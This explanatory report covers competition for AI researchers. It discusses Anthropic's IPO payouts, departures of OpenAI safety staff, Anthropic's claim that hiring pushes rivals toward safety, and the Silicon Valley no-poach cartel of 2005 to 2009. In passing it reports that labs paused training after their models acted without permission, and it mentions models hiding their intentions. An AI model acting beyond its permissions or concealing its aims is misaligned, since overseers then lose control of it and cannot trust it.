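Employees can also become very rich without being offered a fortune. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, put the employees' combined stake at $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of 5,300 people. That is almost half of the $100 million that Meta reportedly offered some researchers in 2025, though Anthropic did not choose to pay its employees that amount.

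Much of the stake consisted of stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. According to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other equity awards. Companies normally set the price of an option at the estimated value of a share on the day they grant it. An employee with one million options at the average price would have seen their value change as follows:

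| Date | Share price | Value of one million options |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the grant | About $2.91 | Less than $2.9 million |
| Listing price, 19 November 2026 | $83 | $80.1 million |
| End of the first day | $97.17 | $94.3 million |
| 30 November 2026 | About $105 | About $102 million |

Anthropic decided only how many options to grant, and investors drove the rest of the increase in their value by paying more for the shares. On the first day of trading, the employees' 2.9 billion options and awards gained about $41 billion, although Anthropic had not given anyone a raise. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) cites an estimate that 598 employees, not counting the founders, each held more than $100 million at the listing price. Those holdings are not evidence that Anthropic ever valued each of these employees at that amount.

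The value on the day of the grant can understate what a company thought it was giving. If Anthropic's leaders had privately believed that each option had a one-in-five chance of gaining $80, they would have valued a million of them at $16 million. An observer can't infer what they expected at the time from a 2026 share price. The gap is also smaller for people who joined recently and received shares at a much higher valuation.

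Individual amounts vary widely around the average of $44 million. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million, which leaves nearly half the staff below that. Employees other than the founders could sell only 10 percent of their shares on the first day and another 35 percent after Anthropic reports its results for 2026.

Their remaining wealth depends on how investors value the company in future. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school, told Cameron that the first-day gain of 17 percent was about average for a US listing. He said the valuation assumes Anthropic "wins at absolutely everything". If the shares fell to $43, one million options at the average price would be worth half as much as they were at the listing.

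## OpenAI's safety researchers: does competitive hiring move people into capabilities work?

Most of the well-known safety researchers who left OpenAI from 2024 to 2026 either continued safety work at another company or left the frontier labs. A few moved into capabilities work, but higher pay does not seem to have been the main reason. More of the departures were due to disputes over computing power and the company's direction than to rival offers. But well-known researchers may not be representative, and competition may most affect people choosing their first job.

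### The Superalignment team and its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Alignment means making a system's behaviour match what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. In AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said they aimed to solve the problem by mid-2027. They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then use vast computing power to multiply its work.

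In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised its superalignment effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It also urged successful machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to switch, so OpenAI was trying to move people from capabilities work into safety work.

The promise of chips was also a way to compete for staff. Leike later told the *New Yorker* that it was "a pretty effective retention tool", in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*.

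But the team never received the chips. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team, who said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests. Four people told the *New Yorker* that the team got between 1 and 2 percent of the company's computing power, and one researcher said most of that share was on the oldest machines. When Leike complained, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, told him the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it reserved its better hardware for work that made money.

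OpenAI had not explained how to calculate the 20 percent. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20 percent every year, or 5 percent a year for four years. Even 5 percent a year would have been at least two and a half times what the team reportedly got. The comparison is rough, because the pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company kept adding more.

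The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that a shortage of chips held up its more ambitious ideas. Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members dismissed Sam Altman and OpenAI's staff forced his return. Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough influence to argue for its share of chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

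After Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining team members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI would put more emphasis on testing models in development and less on theories about future ones. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes defended moving the researchers into the main research division but accepted that critics had good reason for doubt. Safety researchers who work alongside the people building a model can influence it earlier, but they lose a manager whose only job is to ask for safety resources.

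OpenAI changed the jobs of about 25 safety researchers at once, without any competitor making an offer. It is unclear how many of them moved into capabilities work. Some continued similar projects on other teams, and an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" said in 2026 that the company's alignment team was one of its largest research programmes and among those with the most computing power. By comparison, Keenable's list of public moves between five labs contains only 33 in twenty months, so a company's own reorganisations may affect who works on safety as much as poaching does.

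OpenAI reorganised its safety staff again later that year. Miles Brundage, who advised the company's leaders on how ready it was for AGI, left in October 2024, partly because of limits on what he could publish, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. OpenAI then dissolved his team. Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, testified in court in 2026 that OpenAI had let the staff look for other jobs in the company, but that she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had led OpenAI's preparations for catastrophic risks, stayed at the company but left that post in 2025 for an internship unrelated to safety.

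### Leike, Sutskever and Schulman

Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving OpenAI and led a team there with much the same research plan. He had already written publicly that he left because safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Anthropic's willingness to hire him made leaving easier, but his dispute with OpenAI came first. Without a rival lab to go to, he would have had to stay on a team short of computing power or stop working on the most capable models, so competition for staff probably helped keep him in safety research.

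Sutskever founded the company Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Its founders said that a safe superintelligence would be its only product, and that they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. His work there therefore counts as both safety and capabilities work.

John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, led much of the training that turned its language models into ChatGPT. He took over responsibility for alignment after Leike left, and in August 2024 he too went to Anthropic. He said he wanted to focus on alignment and do more technical work himself. He also said OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research, which contradicts Leike's account, though Schulman had been on better terms with those leaders.

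About six months later Schulman left Anthropic for Thinking Machines Lab, Murati's startup, and became its chief scientist. Thinking Machines builds general-purpose models, so this was a move towards capabilities work. He said little publicly about his reasons. He may have wanted founding shares, the chance to work with former colleagues, or the chance to direct a company's research.

### Lilian Weng

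Lilian Weng joined OpenAI in 2018 and first worked on robotics. After OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, she built up the team responsible for the safety of its released models. She left in November 2024 and co-founded Thinking Machines with Murati.

At the end of July 2026 she resigned from the startup for health reasons. A day later, OpenAI confirmed that she was rejoining the company to research recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. Reports differ on whether she will lead this research. The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*, which relies on reporting by The Information, says she will work on it. 0dev's *Lilian Weng Rejoins OpenAI to Lead Recursive Self-Improvement AI Team* and the Chinese outlet 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) say she will lead it.

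Weng's career is the clearest example of a move from safety to capabilities, but she had left safety work when she helped start Thinking Machines, more than a year and a half before OpenAI hired her. She was also already interested in AI self-improvement. According to NeuronFeed, while still at Thinking Machines she published a review of 35 papers on improving AI systems through the software that manages a model's tools and instructions.

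Competition probably still made the move easier. By May 2026, 13 of the startup's 42 founding members had left, while Meta and OpenAI were offering very large pay packages. Those departures may have added to the workload that Weng said had made her ill. Nobody has reported what OpenAI is paying her.

### What competition explains

Some people also move to frontier labs from the outside bodies that study or oversee them. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US government's AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025, shortly after a change of administration, and joined Anthropic to work on socially beneficial uses of AI. Paul Christiano moved in the other direction. He left OpenAI in 2021, founded a research nonprofit and became the institute's head of AI safety in 2024.

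| Kind of move | Examples | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Safety to capabilities | Weng, to a startup in 2024 and to self-improvement research in 2026 | Health and workload in 2026, with competition making a new job easy to find |
| | Schulman, Anthropic to Thinking Machines, 2025 | Unclear |
| Safety to safety at another lab | Leike, OpenAI to Anthropic, 2024 | Computing power and the company's priorities |
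| | Schulman, OpenAI to Anthropic, 2024 | A wish to concentrate on alignment |
| Outside body to lab | Kelly, US government to Anthropic, 2025 | Unclear; the government had just changed |
| Out of the labs | Brundage, 2024 | Limits on publishing, and a sense that the job was largely done |
| | Campbell, 2024 | OpenAI had dissolved the team |

None of these people said they moved for money, but few people would say so in public, so their choices are better evidence. Brundage and Campbell almost certainly gave up future pay by leaving the labs entirely. Leike could have had a highly paid job at almost any AI company, and he chose one where he could continue the same research. Competition is most plausible as an explanation for Schulman's second move and Weng's return to OpenAI, because in both cases a company building general-purpose models gained a very experienced researcher.

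Competition for researchers can also affect people who never change employer. If a lab has to pay more to keep its best model-builders, it may have less money and fewer chips for safety research. OpenAI's Superalignment team did not get the chips it sought, and a company under less commercial pressure might have given it more. But OpenAI was also competing for customers at the time, so competition for researchers can explain only part of the shortage.

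### Counts of people

The best-known count of departures from OpenAI's safety staff comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance there until April 2024. He estimated that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that about 16 remained in August 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He described the exits as people "individually giving up". His count excludes staff who worked on the safety of OpenAI's current products.

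Losing 14 people is serious for one company, but we can infer little from it about safety research as a whole. Goldman's list of those who left includes Schulman, Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, all of whom went to Anthropic. If all 14 had continued safety work elsewhere, the field would have lost nobody, even though OpenAI lost nearly half its AGI safety staff.

The size of the whole field is uncertain. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese added up estimated staff numbers at individual organisations and got the equivalent of about 600 full-time technical safety researchers and 500 people in governance and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in his estimate for 2022. Even if all 14 people on Kokotajlo's count had given up safety work, they would be only about 2 percent of the technical total. But growth in the total doesn't show how many people left,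 because new arrivals offset departures.

Better evidence on careers comes from MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. It surveyed people who took part between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. By early to mid-2024, 78 percent of respondents were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently. Only one respondent (1.4 percent) described their work as capabilities research.

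Only 72 people replied, though, or 46 percent of the total, and people who have left safety research have less reason to answer a survey about it. If a fifth of the roughly 85 who didn't reply worked on capabilities, the true share would be about 11 percent. Respondents also classified their own jobs, so someone who trains a company's chatbot to follow instructions could have chosen either label. The survey also predates the largest pay offers, which began in 2025.

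A more convincing study would start with everyone who, on a given date, held a safety job at a lab, a government institute or an evaluator such as METR. It would record where they worked two years later and what they did there. The number of departures is hard to interpret without the total number of staff. Losing five people to the labs would be a serious loss for an institute of 20 but ordinary turnover for one of 300.

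Even that study would miss people who never enter safety research, such as a graduate who would have liked to work on safety but accepts a much better-paid job training models. Such choices may be the main way competition draws people into capabilities work. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing the first jobs of similar graduates before and after 2025, though safety jobs have also become more numerous and better paid since then.

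### Why the categories blur

Safety research can make a product better. In 2022 OpenAI researchers, including Leike and Schulman, published a method for training language models on people's judgements of their answers. Safety researchers had developed earlier versions of the technique to get AI systems to do what people intend. Human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI then used the method to build ChatGPT, so work that began as alignment research helped start the present race.

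Goldman notes that researchers who worried about AGI also developed some of the most effective ways to stop today's models from writing malware or explaining how to make biological weapons. Companies would find it hard to sell their models to large customers without these protections. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic deny that safety and capability inherently conflict. They argue that more powerful models usually follow users' intentions better, although the consequences can be worse when a model does not.

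Safety staff can also help a lab release models sooner. Suppose a lab needs eight weeks to test a model, and a better safety team can run the same tests in five. The lab can use the extra three weeks for more tests or launch earlier. If it launches earlier, its rivals have less time too, and the safety work has sped up the race. A lab with a strong safety team may also find it easier to recruit, as Anthropic does.

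Weng's new subject is just as hard to classify. The Superalignment team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Fortune (2026). A system that could do either job could probably do much of the other, because both involve designing experiments, running them and interpreting the results. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that people will need more powerful AI to make later AI safe, but he also calls the race towards self-improvement risky. Weng's research is capabilities work, but it could also help safety, depending on what OpenAI uses the system to study.

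Some safety work has little commercial value. For example, a researcher who shows that a model is hiding its intentions may delay its launch, which gains the company nothing in the short term. Moves out of such work matter more than moves between two teams that both train models to follow instructions, but job titles rarely show which kind of move a researcher has made.

### The resignations of Coxon and Robinson

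Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research into how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His departure therefore took someone out of capabilities work. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were caught in a race because they believed no rival would be as careful.

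Coxon left the industry, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026), so a better offer cannot explain his decision. He left while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, but this may not have cost him much, because employees usually keep vested shares. High pay may even make such resignations easier, since a researcher who has earned enough can afford to leave on principle.

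David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI's habit of rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. The company releases a model, looks for problems and improves its protections. Robinson wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as systems become more capable, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

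In both cases, the race matters because companies are rushing to release models, not because they are bidding for staff. Holding down pay across the labs would not have addressed either man's complaint. Other departures are harder to interpret. CNN (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, warned that "the world is in peril" when he left in February 2026 but did not say why he was leaving.

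### Whether safety researchers should leave the labs

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked researchers who care most about safety to leave the frontier companies. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he argues that the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also warns of motivated reasoning, writing that he played down the risks for years because he wanted to continue the research he loved.

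Kokotajlo had described a similar problem at OpenAI in 2024. He said that colleagues' opinions and employees' incentives shape which views seem reasonable inside a company, so staff unsurprisingly conclude that their own company should win. Someone who joins a lab to change it may therefore come to share its views.

Bengio accepts that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than the public, which is also the main argument for staying. An employee can examine a model before its release, see the results of failed tests and object before a decision is final. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon in September that AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. He stayed in his job, which probably gave his warning more weight.

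Staff have had some influence from the inside. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI research. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some training, partly in response to such concerns, while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. But OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August. Employees may be able to get training paused after an incident but not to change the company's overall pace.

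Safety researchers whose work needs many chips have a reason to stay at a rich lab, which can spend far more on compute than a nonprofit can. Bengio is recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, and says that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. Anthropic was spending about that much on compute every two days in the third quarter of 2026. If it gave 1 percent of its compute to safety research, that share would be worth about $100 million a quarter. But safety researchers at a rich lab can still be short of chips, as OpenAI's Superalignment team was. LawZero's staff would have a smaller budget, but they would not have to compete with a commercial product for it.

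The effect of leaving also depends on who, if anyone, fills the empty jobs. Suppose ten safety researchers leave a lab for LawZero. If their replacements come from capabilities work, the safety field gains ten people. If they come from universities or government institutes where they already worked on safety, the field gains nobody, and those institutions lose staff they may struggle to replace. If the lab leaves the jobs empty, the field stays the same size, but the lab has ten fewer people who might object to a dangerous release.

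## Anthropic's claim that hiring can push rivals toward safety

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that competition for researchers can make the whole industry safer, because when recruits choose Anthropic for its safety practices, the companies they turned down start to copy those practices. Rivals have adopted several practices that Anthropic adopted early, but government pressure, published research and fear of a scandal explain this at least as well as hiring does. Anthropic's reputation has also helped it hire the people who build its models, and so helped it become one of the leaders in the race.

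### How the mechanism would work

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. After a few do, he writes, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in it. He calls this a race to the top, as opposed to a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts its safety work because its rivals do. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

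Amodei described the method more bluntly at a conference in 2024, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned* (Fore, 2026). He said recruits write to the company they rejected to explain why, and after five such documents that company "gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing. No rival is known to have confirmed his account.

Hiring can push rivals toward safety only if recruits care enough about safety to choose between job offers on that basis. They must also be able to see what a company does before they join. They can read a published policy, but they can't easily check how many chips the safety team gets. OpenAI's promise of chips to its Superalignment team, for example, helped to keep staff even though OpenAI did not honour it. Good recruits must also be scarce, because a company that can hire someone equally good instead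 has no reason to change.

A rival's response should also depend on what the practice costs. Suppose a rival loses ten recruits a year because it lacks some safety practice, and each would have been worth $10 million more than the person it hires instead. The rival loses $100 million a year, so it should adopt the practice if that costs $20 million. Publishing a safety policy and hiring people to run it might cost that much. If the practice is to delay a major model at a cost of $3 billion, the rival would have to lose 300 recruits to make the delay worthwhile, which is about nine times the number of public moves on Keenable's list. Pressure from recruits should therefore spread cheap, visible practices much more easily than expensive ones.

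The pressure may also fade if the candidates who care most about safety all go to Anthropic, because its rivals will then mostly be choosing among people who care less.

### Three practices that rivals share

| Practice | Anthropic | Rivals | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | September 2023 | OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 | Requests from governments, and later laws |
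| Filters against help with biological weapons | In use from May 2025 | OpenAI, from April 2025 | More capable models, and fear of lawsuits and scandal |
| Interpretability research | From its founding in 2021 | Under way at Google and OpenAI before 2021 | Published methods, and researchers leaving Anthropic |

#### Safety frameworks

A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company will test its models for, and which safeguards it will add if it finds them. Anthropic was the first company to publish one, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and 11 others have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success for the race to the top.

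The timing fits Anthropic's claim, but governments were also asking companies to publish safety policies. The British government asked leading developers for theirs before its AI summit in November 2023. OpenAI had announced the team behind its framework in October, so it may have started work before it could lose many recruits over Anthropic's policy. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, and Google DeepMind had released its own four days earlier. California, New York and the European Union later made such documents mandatory. Those rules came too late to explain why OpenAI and Google DeepMind first published frameworks, but they explain why companies now keep them.

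Anthropic's example probably mattered, because it gave governments and rivals a model to work from. That would be a kind of race to the top, but it could have happened even if no recruit had written to a rival.

#### Filters against biological weapons

Classifiers are filters that check requests and answers for content that could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic says some companies have built classifiers similar to its own. But OpenAI had a comparable monitor on two of its models in April 2025, a month before Anthropic switched on its full set of protections. Anthropic had published its research on classifiers a few months earlier, so OpenAI may have learned from it. Both companies were also finding that their models knew more and more biology. A chatbot that helped with an attack would bring lawsuits and public anger, and that is a much stronger reason to build a filter than the chance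 that a researcher will turn down a job offer.

#### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, had done this work at Google and then led it at OpenAI, so the practice came to Anthropic from a rival. Anthropic later influenced the field. In October 2023 it published a way of breaking a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published larger studies of the same kind in mid-2024. However, an independent group had described the method a few weeks before Anthropic did, and both papers were public. Neel Nanda, who led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had previously worked at Anthropic, so in his case the practice spread through a researcher leaving Anthropic rather than choosing to work there.

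The companies' recruiting records would be better evidence than these dates. Amodei's account would be much more convincing if the records showed that rivals tended to adopt the practices candidates had mentioned when turning down their job offers, and to ignore the ones nobody mentioned.

### Anthropic's pull on researchers

Anthropic seems to attract and keep researchers unusually well. Burleigh reports that Amodei called Anthropic's refusal to match Meta's offers in 2025 "a unifying moment for the company". Amodei said Meta was trying to buy commitment to a mission, and he doubted that the people it hired would be the most committed.

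The retention figures of 80 percent for Anthropic and 78 percent for Google DeepMind come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through data such as LinkedIn profiles. They measure the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so they predate Meta's offers. Anthropic was also small at the time. If it hired 200 people in that period, its lead over Google DeepMind comes to four people. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also warns that small headcounts and short histories make retention at Anthropic and OpenAI hard to assess.

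SignalFire also found that for every engineer who left Anthropic for OpenAI, about eight left OpenAI for Anthropic. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to one in Anthropic's favor. SignalFire expected some imbalance because Anthropic was "the hot new startup", but found the scale striking.

Another measure is the number of people a company hires for each one who leaves. OODA Loop gives SignalFire's figures for 2025, and Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, gives those of Zeki Data, a British data company:

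| Company | Hires per departure, SignalFire | Hires per departure, Zeki Data |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.68 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 2.18 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 2.07 | 3 |
| Google | 1.17 | About 2 (Google DeepMind only, third quarter of 2026) |

Both firms rank Anthropic first, but Zeki's figure for it is eight times higher than SignalFire's, partly because they count different people. SignalFire looks at engineering staff in general, while Zeki tracks 20,900 non-managers in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Zeki relies on public information and may miss some people.

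Fast growth also raises this ratio, even at a company that keeps its staff no better than others. Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152 percent a year since 2022. A lab that starts the year with 100 people and grows at that rate gains 152 more people than it loses. With 22 arrivals for each departure, it loses about 7. The same calculation gives about 21 for OpenAI, which grew by 97 percent a year. These estimates are inexact because they combine average growth since 2022 with ratios for 2025 alone, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that Anthropic does lose a smaller share of its researchers.

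Nolan reports that a quarter of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, more than to any other company. The data do not record why anyone moved, but part of the attraction was the chance to get shares before Anthropic went public. Anthropic can no longer offer that, because it listed its shares in November 2026. If it keeps attracting researchers at the same rate in 2027, its reputation for safety will be a more likely explanation.

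### Money and mission

Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to one unnamed source in Axios' *Scoop*, published in August 2026. Every candidate has a culture interview with an Anthropic employee. One applicant recalled the interviewer asking how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety and revenue. Two former employees said the question was not part of the process in their time, while posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, suggest that Anthropic was asking it in 2025.

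The interview question is probably a weak filter. Candidates who have read about it can rehearse an answer, and *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that some spend more than $4,000 on private coaching. One person wrote on Blind that they had admitted they would be unhappy with worthless shares, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. If such answers count against people, the question may favor well-prepared applicants over candid ones.

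Refusing to negotiate pay should work better, because a candidate with a higher offer elsewhere has to give up money to join. But that sacrifice became small as Anthropic's value rose. With employees' stakes averaging about $44 million at the listing, someone who cared only about money also had good reason to join. Losing such a recruit to Anthropic gives a rival a reason to offer more shares, but no reason to improve safety.

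Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic said the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). SignalFire (2026) found that frontier labs in general now have much the same mix of sales, marketing and design staff as large technology companies.

Wealthy employees could also influence decisions about safety. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect Anthropic's mission, can appoint four of the company's seven directors. The seven founders can dissolve the trust if a majority of voting shareholders agree. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that founders and employees could unite against the trust in a dispute over, say, delaying a model by two months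 for extra tests. Amodei said on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident its systems were safe, and would not bend to business pressure.

### Building a faster competitor

Even if every recruit joined Anthropic for its mission, many would still work on making its models more capable. A safety reputation that attracts excellent researchers therefore helps make Anthropic a faster competitor, which gives its rivals more reason to hurry.

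Amodei concedes much of this. He writes that the race to the top works better for a leading company, which has more influence over its rivals, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that a company further back still has some influence, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Still, Anthropic's models were at or near the top of the Intelligence Index for much of 2026, and METR estimated that the company was improving them about twice as fast as before.

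How much Anthropic's hiring adds to the race depends on what its recruits would otherwise have done. Suppose 100 people take capabilities jobs at Anthropic because they trust its record on safety. If 80 of them would have done similar work at OpenAI or Google, only 20 are new to the race, and the 80 now work under Anthropic's safeguards. If 80 would instead have gone to universities or safety nonprofits, Anthropic's reputation has drawn 80 extra people into building frontier models. Researchers' moves to Anthropic from OpenAI and Google DeepMind suggest that the first case is closer to reality for experienced researchers. The second may be closer for people choosing their first job.

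### The dropped pause commitment

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened the policy that its rivals had copied. Version 3.0 dropped a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put the necessary safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

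The cost calculation would predict this, since few safety practices are more expensive than a pause. Anthropic had recruited on the strength of its policy for more than two years and still could not count on its rivals to pause as well. It also blamed slow government action and tests that could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold.

The commitment was never absolute. Williams and Freund point to a footnote in earlier versions that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic broadened that exception in 2024, and OpenAI added a similar one to its own framework in April 2025. Companies can evidently copy each other's exceptions as well as their safeguards. Williams and Freund worry that others will now use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. According to thezvi's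 *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outside observers think Anthropic broke its word, and some conclude that no lab's safety commitments are worth much.

Anthropic did not remove any existing safeguard. It began to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, which led Williams and Freund to view the new version more favourably. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguard if the cost is similar. Under that promise, a rival could lead Anthropic to improve its safeguards without hiring anyone, but the cost condition again excludes the most expensive measures.

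### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build self-improving AI. If that is right, the reputation that was meant to pull rivals toward safety mainly helps Anthropic recruit staff and raise money for the race.

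The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised the statement. It also accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills and of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. The signatories include safety researchers, the economist Oliver Hart and people who want AI built as fast as possible, so they are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead. Some also have commercial interests. Thomas Wolf, for example, co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes freely available models that compete with Anthropic's.

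An Anthropic spokesperson, answering critics in general, told Nolan that the company had tried "to make safety something on which AI companies compete" and remained true to its vision. After Jacob Coxon resigned in September, Anthropic had said it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. That may well be true, but a company with better safeguards than its rivals can still push them all to develop AI faster.

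The criticism could also drive recruits away from Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". People who believe that will not choose Anthropic for its safety practices, but they could use Amodei's method on Anthropic by turning down its offers and writing to say they did so because it dropped its pause commitment.

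## The Silicon Valley no-poach agreements of 2005 to 2009

Recruits can influence AI companies and earn very high pay because the companies compete to hire them. Between 2005 and 2009, a group of Silicon Valley companies suppressed much of the competition for their staff by secretly agreeing not to recruit from each other. The agreements lowered salaries by an estimated 5.6 percent, and the companies later paid $435 million to settle a lawsuit by their employees. A frontier lab that made such an agreement today could owe far more, and prosecutors might also bring criminal charges.

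### What the companies agreed

The film studios Lucasfilm and Pixar, which competed for digital animators, had the most detailed agreement. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2010) in its case against Lucasfilm describes three rules, in force by January 2005:

- Neither studio would cold call the other's employees, which means contacting people who had not applied for a job.
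- Each studio would notify the other when it made an offer to one of the other's employees.
- A studio that made such an offer would not raise it later.

The third rule prevented bidding wars. If Lucasfilm offered $110,000 to an animator earning $100,000 at Pixar, and Pixar responded with $115,000, Lucasfilm could not raise its offer. George Lucas, who ran Lucasfilm, said his company did not have the profit margins for a bidding war. Pixar's president, Edward Catmull, testified that recruiting "messes up the pay structure".

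Steve Jobs ran both Pixar and Apple, and similar agreements soon covered larger companies. These later agreements banned cold calls but did not limit counteroffers. Most of the dates below come from the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2010) in a separate case against the other six companies.

| Companies | In force by | Who had to stop cold calling |
|---|---|---|
| Lucasfilm and Pixar | January 2005 | Both |
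| Apple and Google | Early 2005 | Both |
| Apple and Adobe | May 2005 | Both |
| Apple and Pixar | April 2007 | Both |
| Google and Intuit | June 2007 | Google only |
| Google and Intel | September 2007 | Both |

The agreements banned cold calls, though employees could still apply for jobs at the other companies. The ban mattered because many of the best candidates are not looking for a new job. Employees also learn from cold calls what they could earn elsewhere. They tell their colleagues, who ask for raises, and a company that tries to pay similar amounts for similar jobs may then have to raise pay for whole teams. The agreements could therefore hold down pay even for people whom no recruiter would have called.

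### Enforcement by chief executives

Executives enforced the agreements personally. Judge Lucy Koh's 2014 *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval of Settlements*, issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, includes many of their emails. When Jobs heard that Google was recruiting from the team behind Apple's web browser, he told Google's co-founder Sergey Brin that hiring even one of them would mean war. Google stopped, and Apple's head of human resources told recruiters to add Google to their "hands-off" list.

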